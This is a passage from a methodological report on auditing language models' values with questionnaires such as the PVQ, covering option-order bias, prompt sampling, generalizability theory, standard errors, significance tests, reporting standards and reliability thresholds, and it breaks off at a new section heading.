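Six answer labels can appear in 720 orders, but only two keep the scale in sequence, lowest to highest or highest to lowest. In the others, "like me" might come between "not at all like me" and "a little like me", so the researcher would also be testing whether the model can follow a scrambled list. *Stance Drift* (2026) lists its answers from agreement to disagreement, as most surveys do, and uses the reverse order as a check. Reversing the order moved one of its summary measures only from 0.570 to 0.584.

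In both natural orders, the middle of the list contains the middle of the scale. If a model tends to pick from the middle of any list, its ratings will shift towards 3 and 4 in both orders, and averaging them will not remove the shift. Rotating the list solves this by putting every option in every position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, did this with six models that graded texts on a five-point scale. They used five rotations of the rising scale and five of the falling one, so that each grade appeared twice in each position. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option up to 28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last up to 31% of the time, whereas an unbiased model would choose each 20% of the time.

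Ten random orders worked about as well as the ten balanced ones. In the models that benefited from averaging, three orders produced about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human graders, and five produced about 85%. These models had a text to grade and a description of each grade, which may have helped them use a scrambled scale. For the PVQ, it seems sensible to calculate the score from the two natural orders and use a few rotations to check for bias towards the middle.

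The researcher also has to decide whether each number stays with its label when the list is reversed. If 6 always means "very much like me", reversing the list will not reveal a model's tendency to choose the digit 6. Using both numbering directions with each list order gives four versions, and the researcher then converts all the ratings to the same direction.

Unlike answer options, questionnaire items have no natural sequence to reverse. Forty items can appear in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, so the researcher has to draw some orders at random, ideally so that each item comes early in some runs and late in others. Varying the order is only necessary when the items share a conversation. The researcher also has to sample wordings, because nobody can list every paraphrase of a sentence.

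Averaging over option orders will probably leave some sensitivity to order. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested two small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about general knowledge, and compared each model's answers from two sets of option orders. With one order from each set, the answers differed on 42% of questions for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. After averaging over four orders in each set, they differed on 19% and 15%.

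### Three cases on a six-point scale

Three invented models show what averaging over the two natural orders can and cannot do. "Leans to" is the rating a model would give if option order had no effect.

| Model | Lowest option first | Highest option first | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to 5 and drifts one step towards the last option | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Leans to 6 and drifts one step towards the last option | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |
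| Always picks the first option | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |

In the first case, the drift adds a point in one order and subtracts a point in the other, so averaging cancels it exactly and leaves a score of 5.

The second model drifts just as much, but it leans to 6, the top of the scale, so it can only drift down. It answers 6 when the highest option is last and 5 when the lowest option is last. The average is 5.5, half a point too low, because no upward drift offsets the downward one. Another model that leaned to 6 but had no drift would score 6, and an auditor comparing the two would mistake a difference in how they handle lists for a difference in values. This could easily happen with benevolence items, which many models rate near the top.

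The third model's answers don't depend on the item's content, yet they average 3.5, which looks like a moderate opinion. The model would score 3.5 for benevolence, power and every other value.

Something close to the third case has happened with real models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and averaged their answers over many option orders. After averaging, the base models gave all the options nearly equal probabilities, whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to an even split than to the American population's answers on 19 of the 25. The models also appeared to represent whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. These models are old, but the same mistake is possible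 with any model that mostly responds to the layout of the list.

A model that always picks the first option may still have some information about the content in its probabilities. In an example from Khan and colleagues, a compressed version of the smaller Qwen model was asked what would be most useful in a power failure. It answered A in all four option orders, so it chose each option once. But when the researchers averaged its probabilities across the orders, flashlights and batteries got 0.38 and the next option got 0.24. For a model like this, one reply per order is not enough, so the auditor needs either the probabilities or many randomly sampled replies.

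Averaging removes a bias only if the bias raises the rating in one version by as much as it lowers it in another. Option order has a natural opposite, the reversed order, but an instruction that makes models sound more modest does not. Averaging its scores with those from nine other instructions reduces its effect but doesn't remove it, and if all ten instructions have the same effect, the average keeps it in full.

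A report should therefore give the spread across prompts along with the average. An auditor would notice the gap of 5 in the third case immediately, while the standard error could be tiny after a thousand runs. The spread does not reveal every error. The second model has the smallest gap of the three but has an error that the first does not, so a report should also state how many ratings were at either end of the scale.

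### Testing fewer combinations

Running every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design, can take thousands of calls. Five instructions, five item wordings, five sets of labels and two option orders make 250 prompts per item, or 10,000 calls for a single pass through the 40-item PVQ. A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the versions of each element still appear equally often.

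The simplest example has three components with two versions each. All the combinations would take eight prompts, but these four are enough to balance them:

| Option order | Instruction | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest first | First | Numbers |
| Lowest first | Second | Letters |
| Highest first | First | Letters |
| Highest first | Second | Numbers |

Every version appears twice, and every pair of versions from two different components appears once. The same principle reduces the 250 prompts to 50. The researcher pairs each of the five instructions with each of the five wordings, assigns each of the 25 pairs one set of labels in a balanced pattern, and runs each combination in both option orders. A pass through the PVQ then takes 2,000 calls.

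The drawback of a design like the one in the table is that it mixes the effect of each component with the joint effect of the other two, as *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) explains. If letters seem to lower the ratings, the cause could be a particular pairing of option order and instruction. Researchers usually assume that such joint effects are small, but Schwager and colleagues found that interactions between parts of the prompt left much of the variation in their personality tests unexplained. This mainly matters to an auditor who wants to know which component caused the variation. The overall average is safer, because in the four-prompt design it is biased only if all three components have a joint effect that no pair of them explains.

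*TCARD* (2026) selected only 21 of 455 possible prompts for an experiment on mathematics problems. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, sampled prompts and questions together. Their procedure repeatedly picks a prompt with the fewest runs so far and runs it on one of the least-used questions it has not yet been given. A statistical model then estimates the missing results. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this accurately estimated how scores were distributed over 100 prompts, using as many runs as it would take to test two prompts on every question. The method needs to be tested separately on value questionnaires because it relies on patterns in which questions are hard, and self-ratings have no equivalent of difficulty.

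### QSTN

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht et al., 2025) presents a free software package that automates much of this work. The package can reverse the answer options, shuffle the items, change the labels, remove a "don't know" option, add a middle category, and introduce typing errors or paraphrases. It can also convert the replies into ratings.

QSTN can ask each question in a new conversation, ask them one after another in the same conversation, or put them all in one message. Kreutner and colleagues compared these methods by having ten models play 7,530 real respondents to an American election survey and rate their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. For most models, the answers within each demographic group were distributed more like the real ones when the model could see the other questions. With Llama-3.3-70B, putting all the questions in one message improved the match by about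 8% over separate conversations, although predictions for individual respondents hardly changed. Two smaller models did best with other methods.

Using one message was also much faster. The full test of Llama-3.3-70B took just over an hour and a half, compared with nearly three and a half hours for separate conversations and nine and a half hours for a single long conversation. Kreutner and colleagues recommend one message as the default for studies of this kind, with checks for each model and task.

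An auditor has less reason to follow this advice, because the experiment was meant to imitate people. On the question about gay and lesbian people, showing Llama the other questions moved its answers towards the middle, closer to the human answers. In a value audit, the same shift would be an effect of context that the auditor wants to measure or avoid. Using separate conversations for a 40-item questionnaire also adds little expense.

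The researchers also compared eight ways of obtaining an answer, using about 32 million simulated responses. They advise against reading token probabilities, which matched people's answers clearly worse than a direct choice from the list did on two German surveys, though not on two American ones. They suggest first trying methods that restrict the model to the listed options, again judging by similarity to human respondents. Restriction also creates a problem for an audit if the software blocks every other reply, because the refusal rate would then be zero whatever the model would otherwise have written.

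### Who chooses the prompts

QSTN can generate variants, but someone still has to decide which of them mean the same thing. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), a smaller ChatGPT model wrote the paraphrases and was told to preserve the context. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had people check about 5,000 machine-written instructions for language and reasoning tasks. The checkers accepted 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. A second person reviewed a sample and agreed on more than nine in ten. But since most paraphrases were acceptable, much of that agreement could have come from chance. On the harder benchmark, agreement corrected for chance was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

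Removing the faulty paraphrases barely changed how the models ranked, which is reassuring for tasks with a right answer and around 200 instructions each. A value questionnaire with five wordings per item is more sensitive to errors, because one bad wording makes up a fifth of the average. It is also harder to judge whether two descriptions of a person are equivalent. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) cites earlier work showing that changing a prompt can alter what a model infers about facts the researcher left out. Replacing "impress other people" with "impress colleagues", for example, suggests a workplace, where ambition may seem more acceptable.

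Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify that two wordings are equivalent, and they settle for variants that researchers might realistically use. That is a reasonable standard for studying research practice. In an audit, the developer has a stake in the result, so people without one should judge whether the wordings are equivalent before they see any scores. They could also give the disputed wordings to human respondents. If people's average ratings differ between two wordings, the wordings are probably not equivalent.

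A developer can improve a score substantially by choosing which prompts to use. Suppose ten acceptable instructions produce power scores of 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.3, 3.5 and 3.8. The average is 2.74. A developer who reports only the five lowest gets 2.16, which would pass a limit of 2.5. The reported range also shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, which makes the result look more stable.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) shows how much choosing prompts could change a score in an extreme case. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29 on average with one paraphrase of each question. Choosing the best of eleven paraphrases for every question raised the score to 55, and choosing the worst lowered it to 9. A developer who had to use one instruction throughout would gain less. There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer selecting prompts this way for a value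 questionnaire, but an auditor could not detect it from the final average.

Fixing the prompts in advance helps only if the developer hasn't already tried them privately. It would be safer for the auditor to draw the prompts at random from a large agreed pool and add some that the developer has never seen.

### Whether the average describes anything a user meets

People use a model with one prompt at a time, and an average over many prompts may not describe its behavior with any of them well. In a rhyme-finding test by Mizrahi and colleagues, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B each scored 74% with their best instruction but averaged 17% and 15% over all the instructions. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the right summary depends on its purpose. A company that builds a product around one fixed instruction needs to know how the model does with that instruction, while the average is more useful for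 describing a model in general. Likewise, an auditor of a chatbot that always runs with the same company instructions should keep those in every prompt and vary the rest.

Maia Polo and colleagues recommend also reporting percentiles of the distribution. The median gives the typical result, and the bottom 5% shows what a user with little skill in writing prompts might get. For a limit on power scores, the auditor would instead look at the 95th percentile, the score that only one prompt in twenty exceeds.

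An informal proposal called opinion fuzzing takes this further by varying the model and a simulated point of view along with the wording, then studying how the answers differ. An audit of one model can't include other models or simulated points of view in its average, because they would change what it measures. But it would be useful to adopt the proposal's idea of having a language model review the first results and direct further runs at the prompts that produced odd answers. The auditor could do this after calculating the main score, to search for conditions in which the audited model answers very differently.

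A defender of averaging could reply that the average estimates a tendency across many uses, even if individual conversations differ from it. Some evidence suggests that averages capture information that single prompts miss. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compared models' scores with a trusted set of reference scores, using 58 prompts. For most of the models, the average over all 58 matched the reference better than any individual prompt did. However, that was a scoring task, and no comparable reference exists for a model's values.

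An auditor can still test part of the claim. If the model has a stable tendency, the averages from a random half of the prompts should predict which values score high and low in the other half, and in prompts written by someone else. The test has to use the differences between values, because a model that always picks the first option would score a stable 3.5 on every value in both halves. The auditor should also look at the individual scores, since an average of 3.5 is misleading if the model has two tendencies and scores 2 under half of the instructions and 5 under the other half.

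Passing this test would show that a tendency holds across ways of giving the questionnaire, but not that it holds across uses of the model. People ask chatbots to draft a complaint or settle an argument, and hardly ever present them with a portrait and six answer labels. Averaging over more wordings of the questionnaire doesn't test the model on the tasks people usually give it.

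## Estimating and reporting the uncertainty of a score

A benevolence score averaged over 20 prompts would differ slightly with another 20 prompts from the same pool. The standard error is the typical distance between such an average and the average over the whole pool. To estimate it, a researcher has to know how much of the variation in the ratings comes from the prompts and how much from random sampling of the model's answers, because repeating a prompt reduces only the effect of the second.

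### Generalizability theory

Researchers in educational testing use generalizability theory to separate sources of error. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to 30 students of Chinese who each wrote four texts. Two people and seven language models marked all 120 texts. The students are the object of measurement, because the marks are meant to show differences between them. The tasks and raters are facets, which are conditions the researchers could have chosen differently. A student may get a low mark because of poor Chinese, a hard task, a strict rater, or a rater who is strict about that task. Classical test theory combines every source except the student's Chinese into a single error term, whereas generalizability theory estimates a variance component for each source.

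Researchers first run a generalizability study, in which they collect ratings under several conditions and estimate the variance components. They then use these components in a decision study to calculate how precise other designs would be, such as one with three raters and two tasks, before running them.

In a value audit, the model is the object of measurement, and the prompts and repeated runs are facets. The items can be treated as fixed or as a sample. The 40-item PVQ always measures benevolence with the same four items, so a researcher can treat them as fixed if the conclusion is about benevolence as those four items measure it. For a claim about benevolence more broadly, the items are a sample, and the error is larger, sometimes much larger. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) estimated how much lowering the temperature increases the disagreement between prompts when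 language models act as judges. For one of its two judges, the choice of items contributed a standard error of 0.0084 to the estimate, and the choice of prompts contributed only 0.0027.

With fixed items, three components remain. The values in the table are invented, but the later examples use them too.

| Component | What it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(prompt) | A prompt raises or lowers the ratings of all the items | 0.16 |
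| σ²(item×prompt) | A prompt affects some items more than others | 0.48 |
| σ²(run) | The same item and prompt get different ratings in different runs | 0.12 |

To estimate the variance components, the researcher gives the model every item under every prompt at least twice. The variance of the ratings within each combination of item and prompt, averaged over all combinations, is σ²(run). The researcher then averages the *R* runs in each combination and subtracts the effects of the item and the prompt. The remaining variance is σ²(item×prompt) + σ²(run)/*R*, so subtracting σ²(run)/*R* gives σ²(item×prompt). The variance among the prompts' average scores is σ²(prompt) + σ²(item×prompt)/*I* + σ²(run)/(*I·R*), where *I* is the number of items. Subtracting the last two terms gives σ²(prompt). In a small pilot, the result can be slightly negative, and researchers usually set it to zero.

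### The standard error

Each rating is the sum of the item's usual level, a shift due to the prompt, a further shift due to the pairing of item and prompt, and a random shift in that run. The variance of an average of *n* independent shifts is the variance of one of them divided by *n*. With *P* prompts, the score averages *P* prompt shifts, *I·P* item-by-prompt shifts and *I·P·R* run shifts. Its squared standard error is therefore

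*SE² = σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(item×prompt)/(I·P) + σ²(run)/(I·P·R)*

The items' usual levels add nothing because the items never change. The following designs all use 400 calls to measure benevolence with four items.

| Design | Prompt term | Item×prompt term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 0.1600 | 0.1200 | 0.0003 | 0.53 |
| 5 prompts, 20 runs each | 0.0320 | 0.0240 | 0.0003 | 0.24 |
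| 20 prompts, 5 runs each | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0003 | 0.12 |
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 0.0016 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.06 |

The run term is the same in every row because the number of calls is the same. Almost all of the error in the first design comes from using a single prompt, and another thousand runs would not reduce that part.

The researcher in the first design would not notice the problem, since 100 runs of one prompt only show the variation between runs. The calculated standard error would be √0.0003, or about 0.017, which is 30 times too small for a claim about the model's benevolence score in general. A report of "4.20 ± 0.03" would be correct for that prompt, but the margin for the general score should be about one point.

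Real data often show the same imbalance. For example, *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) scored models on BBQ, a test of social bias, with 22 ways of constructing the prompt and five runs of each. Prompt construction was the main source of variation in the scores. In one category, the most biased result was 57 times the least biased, and in several others the direction of the bias reversed.

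Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt, and may increase it. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowering the temperature increased the disagreement between prompts on 177 items and reduced it on 55 for one judge. For the other judge, it increased disagreement on 64 items and reduced it on 12. A developer could therefore report near-perfect agreement between runs at a setting where the score depends more on the prompt.

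An auditor can check a standard error without estimating any components. The auditor calculates the benevolence score separately for each prompt, takes the standard deviation of those scores, and divides it by √*P*. In the example, the scores from 20 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 0.53, which gives a standard error of 0.53/√20, or about 0.12. The same calculation works for centred scores if the researcher centres them within each prompt.

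The components are more useful for planning. Suppose the auditor wants a standard error of 0.10 and plans two runs per prompt. Each prompt's score has a variance of 0.16 + 0.48/4 + 0.12/8 = 0.295, so the auditor needs 0.295/0.10², or about 30 prompts. That takes 240 calls for the benevolence items, which is fewer than any design in the table, and 2,400 calls for the whole PVQ.

### When the formula gives too small an error

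The formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the pool, which is not true of prompts built by combining parts. For example, twenty-five prompts made from five instructions and five item wordings contain only five instructions. If the whole prompt component of 0.16 came from the instruction, its term would be 0.16/5 = 0.032 rather than 0.16/25 = 0.0064. This is a realistic concern because Schwager and colleagues found that instructions and option symbols changed answers more than item wordings did in most of their models. The researcher should divide each part's variance by the number of versions of that part, or write new instructions for every prompt.

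Option order adds no sampling error of its own if the researcher runs every prompt in both natural orders of the scale and averages the two, because order is then a fixed part of the procedure.

With few prompts, the standard error is itself uncertain. If prompt scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one with five prompts, and from 0.8 to 1.5 times with 20. The usual correction is to multiply the standard error by a value from Student's *t* distribution, which for a 95% interval is 2.78 with five prompts and 2.09 with 20. An average of 4.20 with a standard error of 0.12 from 20 prompts then has an interval of 3.95 to 4.45.

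A standard error does not include mistakes that every prompt shares. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate teaching from transcripts of school mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. When they split the mismatch into components for the transcript, the item on the rating form, the model and the prompt, the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of it. The models' ratings also agreed with one another more than with those of trained observers, so averaging over more models or prompts would have made the result more stable but still wrong. Training a model to describe itself as kind could likewise raise its benevolence score under all 20 prompts.

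### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same prompts, part of the prompt variation cancels. An instruction that raises both benevolence scores by half a point leaves the difference between them unchanged. An instruction that raises only one model's score changes the difference by half a point. The error in a comparison therefore depends on the model-by-prompt component, which measures how differently the two models react to the same prompt:

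*SE²(difference) = 2 × [σ²(model×prompt)/P + σ²(model×item×prompt)/(I·P) + σ²(run)/(I·P·R)]*

The factor of 2 appears because each model contributes its own error. Suppose the two models share 0.10 of the 0.16 prompt component and 0.30 of the 0.48 item-by-prompt component, which leaves 0.06 and 0.18 specific to each model. With 20 common prompts and five runs, the standard error of the difference is 0.11. It would be 0.17 if each model had answered a different set of 20 prompts.

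An auditor cannot calculate the standard error of the paired difference between two models from their published standard errors, because these do not show how much of the variation across prompts cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The auditor needs each model's score under each prompt. Subtracting one model's score from the other's for every prompt gives *P* differences, and their standard deviation divided by √*P* is the standard error.

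*HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, shows that comparisons between models can be much more stable than individual scores. A terser prompt cut GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58% to 21%, but the order of the models hardly changed between prompts, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. An auditor can't assume the same of questionnaires, because a change of prompt sometimes moves models' scores in opposite directions, as a change of option order does. If a prompt raises one model's score by half a point and lowers another's by half a point, the difference between them changes by a full point. Testing both models on the same prompts then makes the comparison less precise than testing them on separate ones.

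### Why ordinary significance tests fail

In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) tested what happens when researchers ignore variation that comes from shared prompts. They had language models play up to 100 shoppers and asked each shopper, several times, whether a message such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers" made them interested in the product. They mainly compared sneakers with boots. They also split 50 paraphrases of the sneakers message into two halves and compared the halves to find out how often a test would raise a false alarm.

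A sound test at the 5% level should give a significant result in about 5% of comparisons where no real difference exists. The sign test, which counts how many shoppers prefer each message, gave one in 31% to 72% of samples of 50 shoppers, depending on the design and the model. This range excludes one model that always answered yes. In the worst designs Helm and Priebe examined, the rate exceeded 80%.

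The test treats the 50 shoppers as independent, but they all read the same few paraphrases. If one paraphrase sounds more appealing, most shoppers shift together. Adding shoppers made false alarms more frequent because it reduced the test's estimate of uncertainty without adding any paraphrases.

A questionnaire study can make the same mistake with repeated runs. Two models might have equal benevolence scores over the whole pool and the components from the comparison above. A researcher who gives both models one prompt 100 times would calculate a standard error of about 0.024 for the difference, but the actual standard error is about 0.46. An ordinary *t*-test on these scores would give a significant difference more than 90% of the time.

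Helm and Priebe propose a permutation test that counts prompts instead of shoppers. Adapted to two models, it works as follows:

1. For each prompt, subtract model B's score from model A's.
2. Average the differences.
3. Flip the sign of each difference at random, as if the two models had swapped places on that prompt, and average again.
4. Repeat the flipping thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

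In the sneakers comparison, the permutation test produced false alarms in at most 8% of samples, but it needs at least six prompts to give a significant result at the 5% level. With five prompts, there are only 32 patterns of signs, and two of them always tie for the most extreme result, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or about 0.06.

More prompts also make real differences easier to find. With 50 shoppers and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of samples with five paraphrases and 20 runs of each, and in all samples with 20 paraphrases and five runs of each. Helm and Priebe studied yes-or-no answers about shoes from fairly small models and recommend estimating the components again for any other design. They expect the test itself to work for average ratings too.

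A significant result on one prompt may be weak evidence about other prompts. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined a reported drop in accuracy when models face altered versions of familiar mathematics problems. With a simpler prompt format, the drop was significant in only two of the models. In one of them, accuracy fell from 45% to 37% with a p-value of 0.021, which rose to 0.147 after a correction for testing several models.

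Value profiles need the same correction. Comparing two models on ten values takes ten tests, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be about 40%. Shao and colleagues corrected for the 20 scores they tested when they compared their two versions of the instructions. For each score, they ran a *t*-test on up to 90 matched pairs of results. Those tests can show that the second version changed the scores, but two versions give very little information about how much a third would change them.

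### The Dice Roll Method

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies generalizability theory to audits of the brands that language models recommend. The name refers to repeating one prompt many times, like rolling a die to see whether it is fair. The paper examines how many repeats are enough, using the number of brands in an answer, on a logarithmic scale, as the outcome.

The object of measurement is a cell, meaning one model answering one prompt. The reliability coefficient *G* is the share of the variation in averaged results that comes from real differences between cells:

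*G = σ²(cell) / (σ²(cell) + σ²(residual)/n)*

Here *n* is the number of runs, and the residual is the variation between runs of the same cell. In a study of 250 different questions put to three models, the cell component was 0.414 and the residual was 0.080. A single run gives *G* = 0.414/0.494 = 0.84, and five runs give 0.96.

When Gemini answered five versions of one question about gifts, the components were 0.006 and 0.082. Five runs give a *G* of only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. The answers to the different versions were so similar that ten runs of each were too few to distinguish the versions reliably.

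Żatuchin therefore recommends a pilot of about ten runs instead of a fixed number for every audit. Setting *G* to 0.80 in the formula and solving for *n* gives *n* = 4 × σ²(residual)/σ²(cell). This gives one run for the study of 250 questions. It gives 56 for the gift question, but that estimate is too uncertain to determine how many runs are needed.

An auditor of values should be careful with this rule because it counts differences between prompts as signal. If the five versions of a question are meant to be equivalent, a cell component near zero is desirable because it means the wording hardly matters. Under the rule, however, the auditor would have to keep running the prompts until differences between them became visible. Żatuchin states that variation between phrasings calls for a sample of prompts and lies outside the scope of a single-prompt audit. To use the rule for values, the auditor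 would have to make the model, or the value within a model, the object of measurement and count differences between prompts as error.

Predicting precision from a pilot worked well on independent data, including political questionnaires. In one dataset, ChatGPT answered the 62 questions of the Political Compass 100 times under each of five personas. Components from the first ten rounds predicted the reliability of averages over 20 and 50 rounds to within 0.04. In another dataset, 24 models took political orientation tests ten times each. Five runs gave a *G* of at least 0.80 for 22 of them but only about 0.07 for Qwen-14B-chat, so a standard number of runs would have worked for most models and failed badly for one. Across these two datasets and a third, of ability tests, 37 of 39 predictions met the criterion set in advance.

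Detecting a difference between two conditions takes many more runs than a high *G* suggests. In simulations with one model, one prompt and five runs per condition, a standard rank test had only a 15% to 19% chance of detecting a large difference. Reaching an 80% chance took 15 to 25 runs.

The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, from five for exploratory work to 20 for rigorous work. The second version withdraws these recommendations because the figures behind them came from a synthetic data generator, whose output had replaced the study data in the analysis notebook. Some other results came from a field that counted the word "Research" in the answers. The author is affiliated with a company that uses the protocol in a commercial product. The correction is detailed and candid, and the errors show why an auditor should be able to recalculate a reliability figure from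 the raw replies.

### Why more items may not help

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studies benchmarks in which one language model, the judge, scores the answers of others. The systems under test are the object of measurement. The main study covers 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5.

The error includes a system-by-judge component, because a judge may favour some systems over others. The formula divides it by the number of judges and by nothing else. With a single judge, reliability therefore has a ceiling, however many items the benchmark contains:

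*ceiling = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system×judge))*

On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, differences between systems made up 4.5% of total variance, and reliability had a ceiling of 0.60. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 with 30 items would take 25 judges. After Anand excluded three judges that few people would choose today, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and five judges were enough. Anand concludes that a reliability figure is undefined without a statement of which judges it covers.

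The choice of prompt affects a model's questionnaire score, much as the choice of judge affects a contestant's score. Suppose that the variance between models is 0.12 and the model-by-prompt component is 0.06. With one prompt, reliability cannot exceed 0.12/0.18, or 0.67, even with a thousand items and unlimited runs. With four prompts, the maximum is 0.89. Reliability also depends on the pool the prompts come from. A developer who draws 20 near-identical paraphrases will get a small standard error, but it won't reflect how much the score varies across other wordings.

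The best remedy was often to change the scoring procedure. On matched data, using MT-Bench's own template, scale and reference answers instead of a general rubric reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986, although a system shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system shown second. A questionnaire that asked models to choose between two portraits might improve similarly, but it would be a new instrument and need its own validation.

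Anand prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between two systems, rather than a reliability coefficient. This suits an audit of two models because a reliability coefficient depends on the variance between models, which nobody can estimate from only two. In the questionnaire example with common prompts, the minimum detectable difference would be about 0.21 points. The name is slightly misleading because an audit would miss a true difference of exactly that size about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.30 points.

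Published papers often report improvements smaller than the minimum detectable difference. With 30 items and one judge, that difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points across Anand's four sets of items. Anand also collected 60 improvements from papers and converted them to the same scale, where their median was 0.28 points. All 17 of the improvements measured on MT-Bench were below the minimum detectable difference for that benchmark.

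### What a report should contain

Few papers give enough detail to check such claims. In Anand's survey of papers that used a judge model to compare systems, 91% named the model but only 39% gave its version. About 46% reported any uncertainty, and 20% stated whether the evaluation was repeated.

The dates and the original replies matter as much as the statistics. In the Political Compass data, Żatuchin compared the first 50 rounds with the last 50 and found that the answers had shifted in 16% of the combinations of question and persona, but in none of those with politically neutral questions. In Anand's study, the software initially returned a stored copy of an earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeated requests, so the variation between runs appeared to be zero. Anand discovered this from the identifier attached to each reply.

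An auditor could check a questionnaire report against this list:

| Item | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Model version and date | The exact version, and the date and time of every run |
| System prompt | The full text of any standing instructions, or a statement that there were none |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limits, use of reasoning, runs per prompt, and whether the software could return stored replies |
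| Every prompt | The full text of all prompts, including pilots, and the rule for choosing them |
| Invalid-answer rate | The share of refusals and unreadable replies for each value and prompt, and how the score treats them |
| Mean | Raw and centred scores for each value, with the direction of the scale |
| Spread by source | The components for prompts, item-by-prompt effects and runs, with the number of versions of each part of the prompt |
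| Interval | A 95% interval that covers new prompts as well as new runs; for two models, an interval for the difference |
| Stability of the value ranking | For each pair of values, the share of prompts under which the same one scores higher |
| Raw data | Every reply with its prompt, time and identifier, in a form that lets the auditor recalculate the score |

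## Setting a minimum level of consistency

Once the standard error of a score is known, someone has to decide how large an error is acceptable. A consistency threshold is the minimum level of agreement between repeated measurements that an auditor requires to use a score. Psychologists have used such thresholds for decades, mostly with a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha, and applying the same numbers to language models would be convenient.

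### Cronbach's alpha and its conventions

Alpha measures whether the items of a scale rise and fall together from one respondent to the next. For a scale with *k* items,

*α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)*

All the variances are across respondents. If people who rate one benevolence item high also tend to rate the other three high, total scores vary a lot and alpha is close to 1. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0.

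Alpha rises with the number of items, even if the items are no more strongly correlated with each other. Suppose four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. The item variances add up to 4. The six pairs, each counted twice, add 3.6, so the total has a variance of 7.6 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/7.6), or 0.63. Ten such items would have an alpha of 0.81. The 40-item PVQ has only three to six items per value, which helps to explain why its average alpha is just 0.64 when people answer it.

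Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual benchmarks for human tests. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces the 0.70 to a 1975 article by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* recommends about 0.70 for early research, 0.80 for basic research, and at least 0.90 when an important decision about a person rests on the score. Many later researchers used 0.70 regardless of the purpose. An audit decision about a particular model is closest to the case that calls for 0.90, but no value in the 40-item PVQ reaches that level even when people take the test.

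### One model is not a population

Alpha is only meaningful if respondents differ. When a model gives the same answers in every run, all the variances are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. If tokens are sampled at random and each item has its own conversation, the ratings vary independently, so alpha is about 0. A perfectly consistent model therefore has no alpha, and a nearly consistent one has an alpha that would disqualify any human test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) omits alpha because it is unclear what a sample of individuals would be for a language model.

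A researcher could count each prompt as a respondent, but alpha would then rise as differences between prompts made the score less steady. With the invented variance components from the previous section (0.16 for prompts, 0.48 for item-by-prompt effects and 0.12 for runs) and one run per prompt, alpha for the four benevolence items is 0.52. If the prompt component were three times as large, alpha would rise to 0.76 and pass the 0.70 mark, but the standard error of the score for 20 prompts and five runs would also rise, from 0.12 to 0.17. Alpha rises because an instruction that raises all four ratings by a point has the same effect on the formula as a more benevolent person.

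Putting all the items in one conversation can also raise alpha. Lin points out that if a superficial feature of the prompt determined the first answer, later answers that merely match it are not evidence of an underlying trait.

### Substitute populations

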